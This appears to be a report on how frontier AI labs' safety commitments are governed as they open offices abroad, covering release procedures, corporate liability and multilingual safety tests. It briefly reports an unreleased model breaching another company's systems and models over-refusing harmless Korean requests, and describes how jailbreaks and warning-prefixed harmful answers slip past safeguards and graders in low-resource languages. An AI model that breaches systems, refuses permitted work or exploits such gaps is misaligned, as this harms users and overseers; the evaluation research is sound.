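# International expansion of frontier AI labs and the governance of their safety commitments

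## What labs have promised and what they are opening abroad

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, while Google DeepMind works mainly from London but is owned by Google, an American company. The labs have users around the world, and in late 2025 Reuters reported that nearly 80% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, came from outside the United States. OpenAI opened its first office abroad in 2023, and Anthropic opened its fifth Asia-Pacific office in October 2026.

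The labs' safety commitments have not spread out in the same way. A safety commitment is a promise, voluntary or required by law, about how a lab will test, secure, release or withhold its models. Staff at headquarters write most of these promises for the whole company. A lab's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and a host country is any other country where it has users, staff, a subsidiary or a data centre. Expansion adds host countries, each with its own regulators, languages and customers, but the company still has one safety policy. What happens to that policy depends on who has influence over it, which in turn depends a good deal on what the policy promises.

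### What a safety framework contains

A lab usually makes its main promises in its safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the lab will apply when a model reaches them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, several developers have voluntarily published such frameworks since 2023.

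A lab's obligations under its safety policy depend on what its models can do. The lab identifies how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it by itself. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes realistic, and tests its models against that threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that labs typically plan these tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and design them to bring out a model's full abilities. If a model crosses the threshold, the lab must strengthen its safeguards, and if it cannot, its own rules require it to halt.

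One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. For such models, Anthropic promises what it calls ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous material, though trusted users can get exemptions. Outside testers earn bounties for finding ways around the screening, and security controls guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it. Applying these protections abroad requires someone to decide which laboratories in Seoul or Bengaluru count as trusted users, and to check that the screening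 works as well in Korean as in English.

Labs' safety frameworks vary more than their common outline suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists differences in how labs define risk tiers, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. In the worst case, some labs would delete a model's weights, while others would only pause development.

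Labs also rewrite their safety commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The reasoning is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic also took on new duties in this version, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. By July 2026 it had issued four more versions, so the company can change such a policy within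 weeks, even if a foreign ministry is relying on it.

### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a worldwide promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, that 16 organisations had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all 16. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia and Magic, both American, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the increase in Chinese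 signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris.

AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to assess the risks of its models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the signatory would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to these commitments and to report publicly on how they were carrying them out, except where publication would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information.

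Host countries have almost no role in the arrangement. The signatories agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, "including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", and to share details they could not publish with those governments or other trusted actors. They defined a company's home government by the location of its headquarters. A country where a company has millions of users but no headquarters therefore has no specific right to be consulted. The closest provision is each company's promise to explain how, "if at all", outside parties such as governments and the public take part in assessing risks.

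The commitments are voluntary. No court enforces them, and the signatories provided for no inspector or penalty. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly, as Anthropic did in 2026. Whether Anthropic's revision fits the spirit of the Seoul commitments is debatable, because the 2024 promise not to deploy has no exception for competitors' actions. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's release but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

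Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally from early 2025, lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In November 2025 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones, and a month later *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks. Two governments had presented the pledge as a global first, but nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries.

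Publishing a framework is also easier than implementing it. In *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, credited Anthropic and xAI with having substantially implemented theirs, based on the companies' own survey answers. It could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. Eight months later, the institute gave xAI a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The overall grade covers more than the framework, so the two findings do not strictly conflict, but they are a reason to be wary of companies' self-reports.

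### Five forms of presence abroad

To say that a lab is "in" a country can mean at least five things, and they matter to safety in different ways.

- Users alone, who reach the model over the internet, add exposure: people in the country can benefit from it or come to harm through it, while nobody from the lab is there.
- A sales or policy office adds employees who know local customers and officials, and whose own success depends on them.
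- A research office adds people who build or test the models and can therefore affect safety from the inside.
- A subsidiary, a separate legal company that the lab's parent company owns, adds a legal person that local authorities can address.
- A data centre adds hardware on another state's territory and, if the lab runs its models there, a copy of the weights.

The forms of expansion overlap. When Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, it introduced the head of its Japanese business as Representative Director, the title in Japanese company law for the person who can act for a company. Anthropic therefore presumably has a Japanese subsidiary as well as an office. Offices can also lead to data centres. w.media's *Anthropic opens Sydney office as it explores AI infrastructure expansion* (2026) linked the company's Australian plans to the possibility of local computing capacity, and OpenAI pursues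 computing projects with governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme.

### What the new offices are for

Of the new offices, London is most clearly a research office. OpenAI (2023) announced it as a site for research, engineering, and sales and marketing. In a later statement on its partnership with the British government, OpenAI said it had more than 100 staff in London, including researchers and engineers. The company has since chosen the city for its largest research hub outside the United States. According to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*, staff there will "own key components" of OpenAI's frontier research, and their work includes developing safe models.

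OpenAI describes its other sites differently. OpenAI (2024) presented its Paris office as a way to join the French AI industry. In Singapore it founded an "applied" AI lab, meaning one that puts models to use in businesses and public services. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information valued OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, puts the number of jobs at roughly 200.

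Anthropic has explained its Asian expansion mostly by demand. Anthropic (2025) justified the planned Seoul office by saying that revenue in the region had grown more than tenfold in a year. At the Tokyo opening, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company's reason for opening there was that Claude use per person is among the highest in the world. The dates in the table come partly from Capacity's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office to build strong AI partnerships* (2026). The companies or their host governments stated the functions listed: Anthropic for Bengaluru, Anthropic (2026) for Milan and Anthropic (2026) for Seoul.

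| Date | Lab and city | Stated function | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (announced) | OpenAI, London | Research, engineering, sales and marketing | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | OpenAI, Paris | Joining the French AI industry; first office in continental Europe | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, Tokyo | Work with industry, government and cultural institutions | Anthropic; Capacity |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Bengaluru | Technical help for business customers and startups | Anthropic; Capacity |
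| March 2026 (announced) | Anthropic, Sydney | Meeting demand from companies, startups and research organisations | w.media |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Singapore | Applied AI lab | Ministry of Digital Development and Information; Constantin |
| May 2026 (announced) | Anthropic, Milan | Support for Italian companies, researchers and developers | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Seoul | Work with companies, startups, developers and researchers | Anthropic |
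| October 2026 | Anthropic, Singapore | Serving a market with heavy Claude use; exchanges with the government on model testing | Ang; Constantin |

OpenAI has other offices, including ones in Dublin and Tokyo. By May 2026 Anthropic also had offices in London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich.

Anthropic did not describe a safety research team in its announcements for Tokyo, Bengaluru, Milan or Seoul. Other organisations were to do much of the safety work it mentioned in Asia. In Korea, Anthropic offered up to 60 academic researchers access to Claude for work on safety and related topics, and agreed with the science ministry to test the model's safety in Korean together with the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. In India, it is working with two outside organisations, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, to build tests of how well Claude performs in Indian languages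 on tasks in fields such as farming and law. These tests are useful, but they concern quality of service more than catastrophic risk. Going by what the two companies have said, most of the new offices exist to sell their products, though companies write such announcements for customers and ministers and may simply leave the researchers out.

### Two claims about expansion

When OpenAI announced its London office in 2023, it wrote that the move showed its commitment to "bring in diverse perspectives". Three years later, Anthropic wrote of its Milan office that a good transition to advanced AI requires "more voices, not fewer". Both statements express an optimistic view that this report calls the diversity claim, which is that a lab working in more countries hears from more kinds of people and therefore makes better decisions about safety. It is almost trivially true that such a lab hears from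 more kinds of people. But for its decisions to improve, what those people know has to reach whoever decides on a threshold, a test or a release, and OpenAI's announcement described no way for that to happen beyond working with "local communities and policy makers".

The pessimistic claim, here called the dilution claim, is that distance and local commercial pressure weaken central oversight. No company's announcement makes this claim. It starts from the incentives of the head of a country office, who answers for revenue and for good relations with ministries. Both can suffer when headquarters delays a launch or refuses an exemption from a safeguard. Headquarters also often has to rely on that same office to learn what local customers are doing with the model. On this account, exceptions accumulate over time that nobody would have approved as a general policy.

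Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is a larger change than any exception a country manager could plausibly win. The company attributed the change to competition between developers and did not cite foreign offices. A lab's headquarters can also weaken a safety framework, so expansion is not to blame for every loosening that happens while a lab is expanding.

The diversity and dilution claims can both be true of the same office. Employees in Seoul might notice that a safeguard fails in Korean and get it fixed, and in the same month press headquarters to relax another one for a large customer. Neither claim holds for a sales office whose staff have no say over models, because it can neither improve the safety policy nor weaken it much. Several of the offices in the table may be like this. Evidence for the diversity claim would be a test, threshold or safeguard that a lab changed because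 of something people abroad knew. Evidence for the dilution claim would be an exception that a lab granted for a local market, or a breach that headquarters missed because it happened far away.

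## Who decides on safety in a company with offices in many countries

Suppose a lab has trained a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, and its Seoul office has promised the model to a large Korean customer by the end of the month. Whether the customer gets it on time depends on who tests the model, who recommends what to do, who gives permission and who can overrule that permission.

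### One release decision, step by step

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers all of the company's public models and comes out every three to six months. Anthropic can release a model between reports, but it promises to publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first release outside the company. The main tests in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "early warning evaluations", which measure how close a model has come to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. The company may skip the full assessment for a small, private release, for example to a few trusted testers, but somebody in its governance structure must first accept the risk. A pilot for one foreign customer might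 qualify as such a release.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development, whatever the plans for release. These rules may soon change. OpenAI said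 in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's experts draft a risk assessment and send it, with comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the safety policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead.

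Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it never identifies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, fairly describes the framework's governance section as thin, since it is one paragraph long and names no committee or officer. Google's annual account of its responsible AI work provides some of the missing detail (Google, 2026). A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while products built on them go through separate reviews. A Google country team that wants a new feature for its market would presumably deal with the product reviews, after the forum had approved the underlying model.

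### Who can overrule the decision

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees major releases. OpenAI (2025) described its authority in a statement before the Paris summit: the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. At Google, members of senior management and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sit on an AGI Futures Council that complements the launch reviews. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

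Anthropic has both a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Ordinarily, the board and the trust learn about a Risk Report only after it has been approved. But both must approve the report if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve a release, also makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether the release needs anyone else's approval.

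The trust can also demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the review may come too late to affect the decision. Even if the trust does not ask for a review, Anthropic must arrange one when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

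The first condition is no longer remote. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November 2026 it amended its filing with the US securities regulator to warn investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Meeting that definition is one of the two ways to reach the threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the change. Eight days later, Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

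Control of the board matters more than any of these procedures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company formed by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to a general shareholder vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Rijo reports that the November amendment did not change the structure.

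Host countries have no representation in this arrangement. Anthropic employees will receive a class of share that carries votes on certain limited matters, so staff in Tokyo or Bengaluru may gain a small say, but they would not represent the places where they work.

### The Irish board

The governance provisions in Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework give no role to a country office or a subsidiary's board. In the Seoul example, the country manager can lobby headquarters and can pass on what the customer wants, but has no formal say. The contract might itself need clearance, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. (A subsidiary could still have duties under other documents. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its policy separately.)

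OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for the Californian part. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for compliance with the Code. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight under this Framework for EU purposes".

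The framework gives OpenAI's Irish board a right to be informed and a duty of oversight, but no veto. Those who may propose changes to the framework include the Safety Advisory Group, several heads of department and the executive leadership, but not the Irish directors. OpenAI's legal department decides which changes are necessary, then presents the important ones to the Irish board and the parent company's safety committee "for oversight". On who approves a release, OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the corporate group's leadership decides.

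Company law may give a subsidiary's directors more say over safety than the framework does. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, a principle that English judges settled in Salomon v Salomon (1897) and that most legal systems share. Its directors owe their duties to that company, even if they also work for its parent. If a director of OpenAI Ireland believed that a release would break European law and expose the Irish company to a large fine, they would have good legal grounds to object. The parent could normally replace the whole board, so the directors could not hold out for long. Open resistance would still be awkward for the parent, because a regulator might later ask to see the board's minutes.

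Separate legal personality also protects the parent. If a subsidiary harms someone, the victim can normally claim only against the subsidiary, which may own very little. Courts rarely disregard the separation between the two companies, and when they do, it is usually because the owners have abused it. Victims have had more success arguing that the parent itself was careless.

### When headquarters answers for harm abroad

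The leading English case is Vedanta v Lungowe (2019). More than 1,800 Zambian villagers alleged that the Nchanga copper mine had polluted the water they drank and farmed with. They sued the local company that ran the mine and its parent, Vedanta, in London, and the UK Supreme Court allowed the claim against Vedanta to proceed. Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, saw no need for a special rule about parent companies. Under the ordinary law of negligence, whether Vedanta owed the villagers a duty of care depended on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the running of the mine.

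Lord Briggs described several ways a parent might come to owe a duty of care. It might issue group-wide guidelines with a mistake in them, which subsidiaries then follow. It might issue a policy and then use training, supervision and enforcement to make subsidiaries carry it out. Or it might tell the public that it supervises its subsidiaries in this way, even if it does not.

In Okpabi v Shell (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered a claim over oil spills in the Niger Delta. The Court of Appeal had thrown out the claim against Shell's parent company, partly on the view that a parent does not acquire a duty of care simply by setting policies for a whole group. The Supreme Court rejected any such general limit and let the case continue. Shell's internal documents suggested that it organised its work by business lines that cut across its separate companies, so it was at least arguable that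 the parent shared in managing the pipelines.

American law starts out more protective of parent companies. United States v Bestfoods (1998) concerned who should pay, under a federal pollution statute, to clean up a chemical plant in Michigan. The US Supreme Court held that a parent does not become liable through normal acts of ownership, such as monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies. The parent is directly liable only if it runs the facility itself, and in particular if it manages the operations related to pollution.

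None of these cases concerns AI or any other software. In both English decisions, the court decided only that the claims against the parent were strong enough to go forward, not that the parent was liable. Vedanta later settled.

Part of this reasoning applies to frontier labs. A lab's headquarters writes the safety framework, publishes it and presents itself as the body that enforces it, which is close to what Lord Briggs described. If headquarters chooses a capability threshold badly, the error affects every country. Headquarters also does far more than Vedanta was alleged to have done, because it trains the model and approves its release. Even the narrower American test might not protect it, since a parent that makes the release decision itself is doing more than setting general policies. In most cases, a victim could argue that the lab had released a dangerous product, without relying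 on a theory about parents and subsidiaries. The parent-company cases matter more where a subsidiary is the official provider, as OpenAI Ireland is.

Other parts of the Vedanta case apply poorly to AI labs. Vedanta could tell that a leak from the mine would harm the villagers living beside it, but a lab cannot identify in advance the people whom one of its millions of users might harm. The harms that safety frameworks cover often involve a criminal who misuses the model, and English courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. A claimant might find it even harder to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. The English cases also concerned parent companies based in Britain, while the parents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all American. A claim modelled on Vedanta against any of the three looks plausible only in fairly unusual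 circumstances, such as a serious accident after headquarters had ignored its own published rules.

If close supervision and public promises create a duty under the English approach, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to do less of both. A claimant would probably find it harder to rely on a framework that leaves decisions to an "appropriate governance function" than on one that names the responsible officer. There is no evidence that Google DeepMind chose its wording for this reason, but the incentive exists, and it discourages labs from publishing the detail that outsiders need to check their promises.

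### What happens to headquarters' rules in distant offices

Researchers have studied versions of the dilution claim in other industries for decades, and much of what they found supports it.

The best-known study, Tatiana Kostova and Kendall Roth's *Adoption of an Organizational Practice by Subsidiaries of Multinational Corporations* (2002), surveyed 104 subsidiaries of one multinational across ten countries. All of them were supposed to adopt the same approach to quality management. Kostova and Roth measured whether staff at each subsidiary did what the practice required and whether they believed in it. In some subsidiaries staff followed the rules without much conviction, which Kostova and Roth called ceremonial adoption. Both the host country's institutions and the subsidiary's relationship with its parent, including how far it trusted headquarters, helped to explain the differences between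 subsidiaries.

Ceremonial adoption is a worry for safety because headquarters cannot easily detect it. Staff at an office can complete every form about who receives an exemption from a safeguard and still treat the forms as an obstacle to sales. But the study covers one company and relies on its employees' self-reports. It also measured commitment to a practice, and did not show that anyone was harmed where commitment was low.

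John Gray, Aleda Roth and Michael Leiblein came closer to measuring compliance in *Quality Risk in Offshore Manufacturing* (2011). They compared 30 pairs of pharmaceutical plants. In each pair, the same company owned one plant on the US mainland and one in Puerto Rico. The same regulator inspected both plants under the same rules, and the researchers used its inspection records to estimate the risk of poor quality. On average, the Puerto Rican plants posed a higher risk. The owner and regulator can't easily explain the gap, because they were the same within each pair. Distance from the mainland could explain it, but so could other differences between the sites, such as the local labour market.

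*When the Boss Comes to Town* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) avoids that problem by studying American companies whose managers could reach some of their facilities faster after an airline opened a new route. Violations of the law at those facilities fell. An airline's decision to open a route has little to do with conduct at any one facility, so the easier journey probably caused the fall. This is the best evidence of the three that distance itself matters, and it suggests that managers should visit more often.

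The factory studies probably overstate the danger from distant offices for an AI lab's most consequential decisions. Companies make drugs and copper in many places, and workers at each site can follow the rules well or badly. A lab makes a model once and serves the same weights to customers in Seoul, Milan and San Francisco. No country office can retrain the model or switch off its classifiers, and under the three labs' procedures, a small central group approves its release.

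That reply works for training and release, but somebody still has to judge who counts as a trusted user, whether a customer's explanation for a suspicious request is believable, and whether a ministry's special version of a product needs another round of tests. Even when headquarters makes these decisions, it often depends on the local office for the facts. Anthropic requires a senior officer to review "major" contracts, so many smaller ones may not get that review. If dilution is happening at frontier labs, it is most likely in these smaller decisions. A lab could let outsiders check by publishing how many exemptions it grants in each country and why.

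When a company centralises safety decisions, a mistake at the centre affects everyone at once. Some of the most serious failures also happen before any country office is involved. Axios reported that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the incident led OpenAI to change several of its safety practices. Closer supervision of sales staff abroad would not have prevented the breach.

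### DeepMind, a London lab with an American parent

Google DeepMind reverses the usual geography because much of its expertise is in London and its owner is in California. If distance weakened safety as the dilution claim predicts, complaints would come from people in London, which is roughly what happened.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. As part of the deal, the founders reportedly obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics board and would not put DeepMind's technology to military use. They then spent years trying to win more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind had sought a separate legal structure, similar to those non-profits use, on the grounds that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring without agreeing. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research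 group, to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders had wanted to protect their safety commitments from headquarters, whereas the dilution claim is that branches weaken the commitments headquarters has made. The founders' worry was reasonable. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, and the new principles applied in London as well as in California. But Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then head of the merged lab, co-wrote the announcement, so headquarters did not simply impose the change on London.

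The Launch Review forum that approves model releases belongs to Google DeepMind, so much of the routine authority over safety is probably still close to the researchers. Above it are Google's management and Alphabet's directors, some of whom sit on the AGI Futures Council. The framework has become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave examples of the bodies that would review the company's response to a dangerous capability, including two safety councils within Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind names none in version 3.1.

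DeepMind had more bargaining power than any sales office is likely to have. Its researchers were among the best in the world and its founders had negotiated conditions before they sold the company, yet Google could still refuse to give it a separate legal structure. A foreign office with valuable expertise can expect headquarters to listen to it, but without a legal right to refuse, such as a board veto, it depends on headquarters continuing to listen.

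## How knowledge from staff and users abroad reaches safety decisions

An office without a veto can still change a decision by giving headquarters new information. Suppose a bank clerk in Hyderabad investigating a fraud asks a lab's model about it in Telugu. The reply includes a warning that the request is harmful, then explains much of how the fraud works anyway. For her discovery to make the model safer, she has to recognise it as a safety problem and report it to the lab. The report then has to reach someone who can change a test, a safeguard or a release, and that person has to act on it.

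Any of these steps can fail. The clerk may think the answer is an ordinary mistake, and criminals who discover the same weakness will not report it. If she tells the lab's sales staff, they may not know whom to pass it to, or may not want to complicate a contract. Engineers at headquarters who cannot read Telugu may run the conversation through an automated grader, which passes it. Even if they accept the problem is real, they may leave it unfixed because the fix would make the model refuse too many harmless questions.

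### What native speakers noticed

In 2025, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU ran two joint tests of models in several languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two chat models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes tested the models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human annotators judged whether each response was safe and relevant.

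On average, the annotators accepted about 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. They were weakest on jailbreaks, and in three of the languages at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

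The institutes also had a third language model grade the responses, to see whether it could replace the human graders. Its grades differed from theirs on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the automated grader accepted responses that opened with a warning but went on to something harmful.

Annotators needed to know a place as well as its language to notice some of the problems. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that the grader misjudged regional context and did not account for people sometimes making sensitive information public on purpose. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, the models tended not to refuse directly, because speakers of those languages would find that impolite. An engineer who searched translated answers for a plain "no" could easily miscount the refusals.

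The other joint test covered AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. A larger closed-weight model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed about 23%. English had the highest overall pass rate by a small margin, but only because of the larger model's results, and no language was consistently safer across task types.

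These pass rates reflect both how safely the agents behaved and how well they could use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not work the tools. The automated graders did worse than in the chat test. They disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. Disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

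Both exercises relied mainly on single runs and a few annotators, and the models are well behind today's best, so the results cannot show how much less safe a current frontier model is in Telugu than in English. They are better evidence that a lab's headquarters will miss problems a native speaker would see if it leaves the grading of foreign-language answers to another model, and that it will miss more of them in some languages than in others.

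### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap vary widely. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found that models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in the four other languages. The gap was probably smaller in the institutes' chat test partly because that test included harmless prompts, which even a model with weak safeguards can answer acceptably. Most of the languages in the institutes' test also have far more written text for a model to learn from than the West African languages do.

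*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. In languages with little training text, models often complied with harmful requests while answering harmless ones as usual, so they had not simply stopped following instructions. Their internal activity still showed whether a request was harmful, but that information no longer led reliably to a refusal. If this is right, a lab might be able to repair the gap without teaching the model much more of the language, but someone would first have to tell the lab that the gap exists.

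The results for Korean are different. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) is a joint project of the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. The researchers expected safeguards designed around American settings to fail in Korean ones. They wrote or adapted 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, and gave them to 14 models in English and Korean. For some tasks they also replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the setting.

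Contrary to the researchers' expectation, 12 of the 14 models produced less harmful material in Korean than in English on tasks with no local references. Across the models, the average difference was about 10 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers made the same requests without jailbreak tactics, the closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open-weight models complied 6 points more often.

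Lee and colleagues suspect that the tactics, which people had refined against American models, became somewhat less effective when translated. An attacker who worked in Korean from the start might therefore do better than their main result suggests. They also found that models refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often as in English. So a Seoul office may hear more complaints about excessive caution than about danger. Such complaints can be accurate, and a lab will sometimes be right to loosen a safeguard in response.

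Translating a test can introduce errors that look like model failures. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated an English test of agents' abilities into ten languages. They attributed 55% of the resulting performance gap to the models themselves and found translation faults in at least 6.4% of the cases. The test didn't measure safeguards, but a lab that translates its English safety tests faces the same difficulty and needs someone who can tell whether a bad result comes from the translation or the model.

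The locations of labs' new offices do not match this evidence very well. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly expanded into Europe and the richer parts of Asia, where the main languages have plenty of text and customers have money. Bengaluru is a partial exception. The worst results come from West African languages, and labs have much less commercial reason to hire people who speak them.

### Contributing to a test and controlling it

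The joint tests include one clear case of local knowledge changing what evaluators tested. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, including ones on phishing and impersonation. This meets the standard for the diversity claim, except that it was a government test rather than a lab's.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how much control came with that contribution. The Kenyan researchers also translated and graded material in Kiswahili, and are co-authors of the report. But the published records do not show them running any model. The institute leading that part of the exercise ran their tasks, using its own scoring methods. Canada has no documented model runs either, so a country's wealth does not fully explain who did what. Both countries may have preferred this division of labour, and Adan and colleagues caution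 that some roles may have gone unreported.

Staff in a lab's country office could end up in the same position. If they can suggest test questions but cannot run the tests, they cannot verify headquarters' claim that it has fixed a problem, or check whether the problem returns when the model changes.

### Asking people without opening an office

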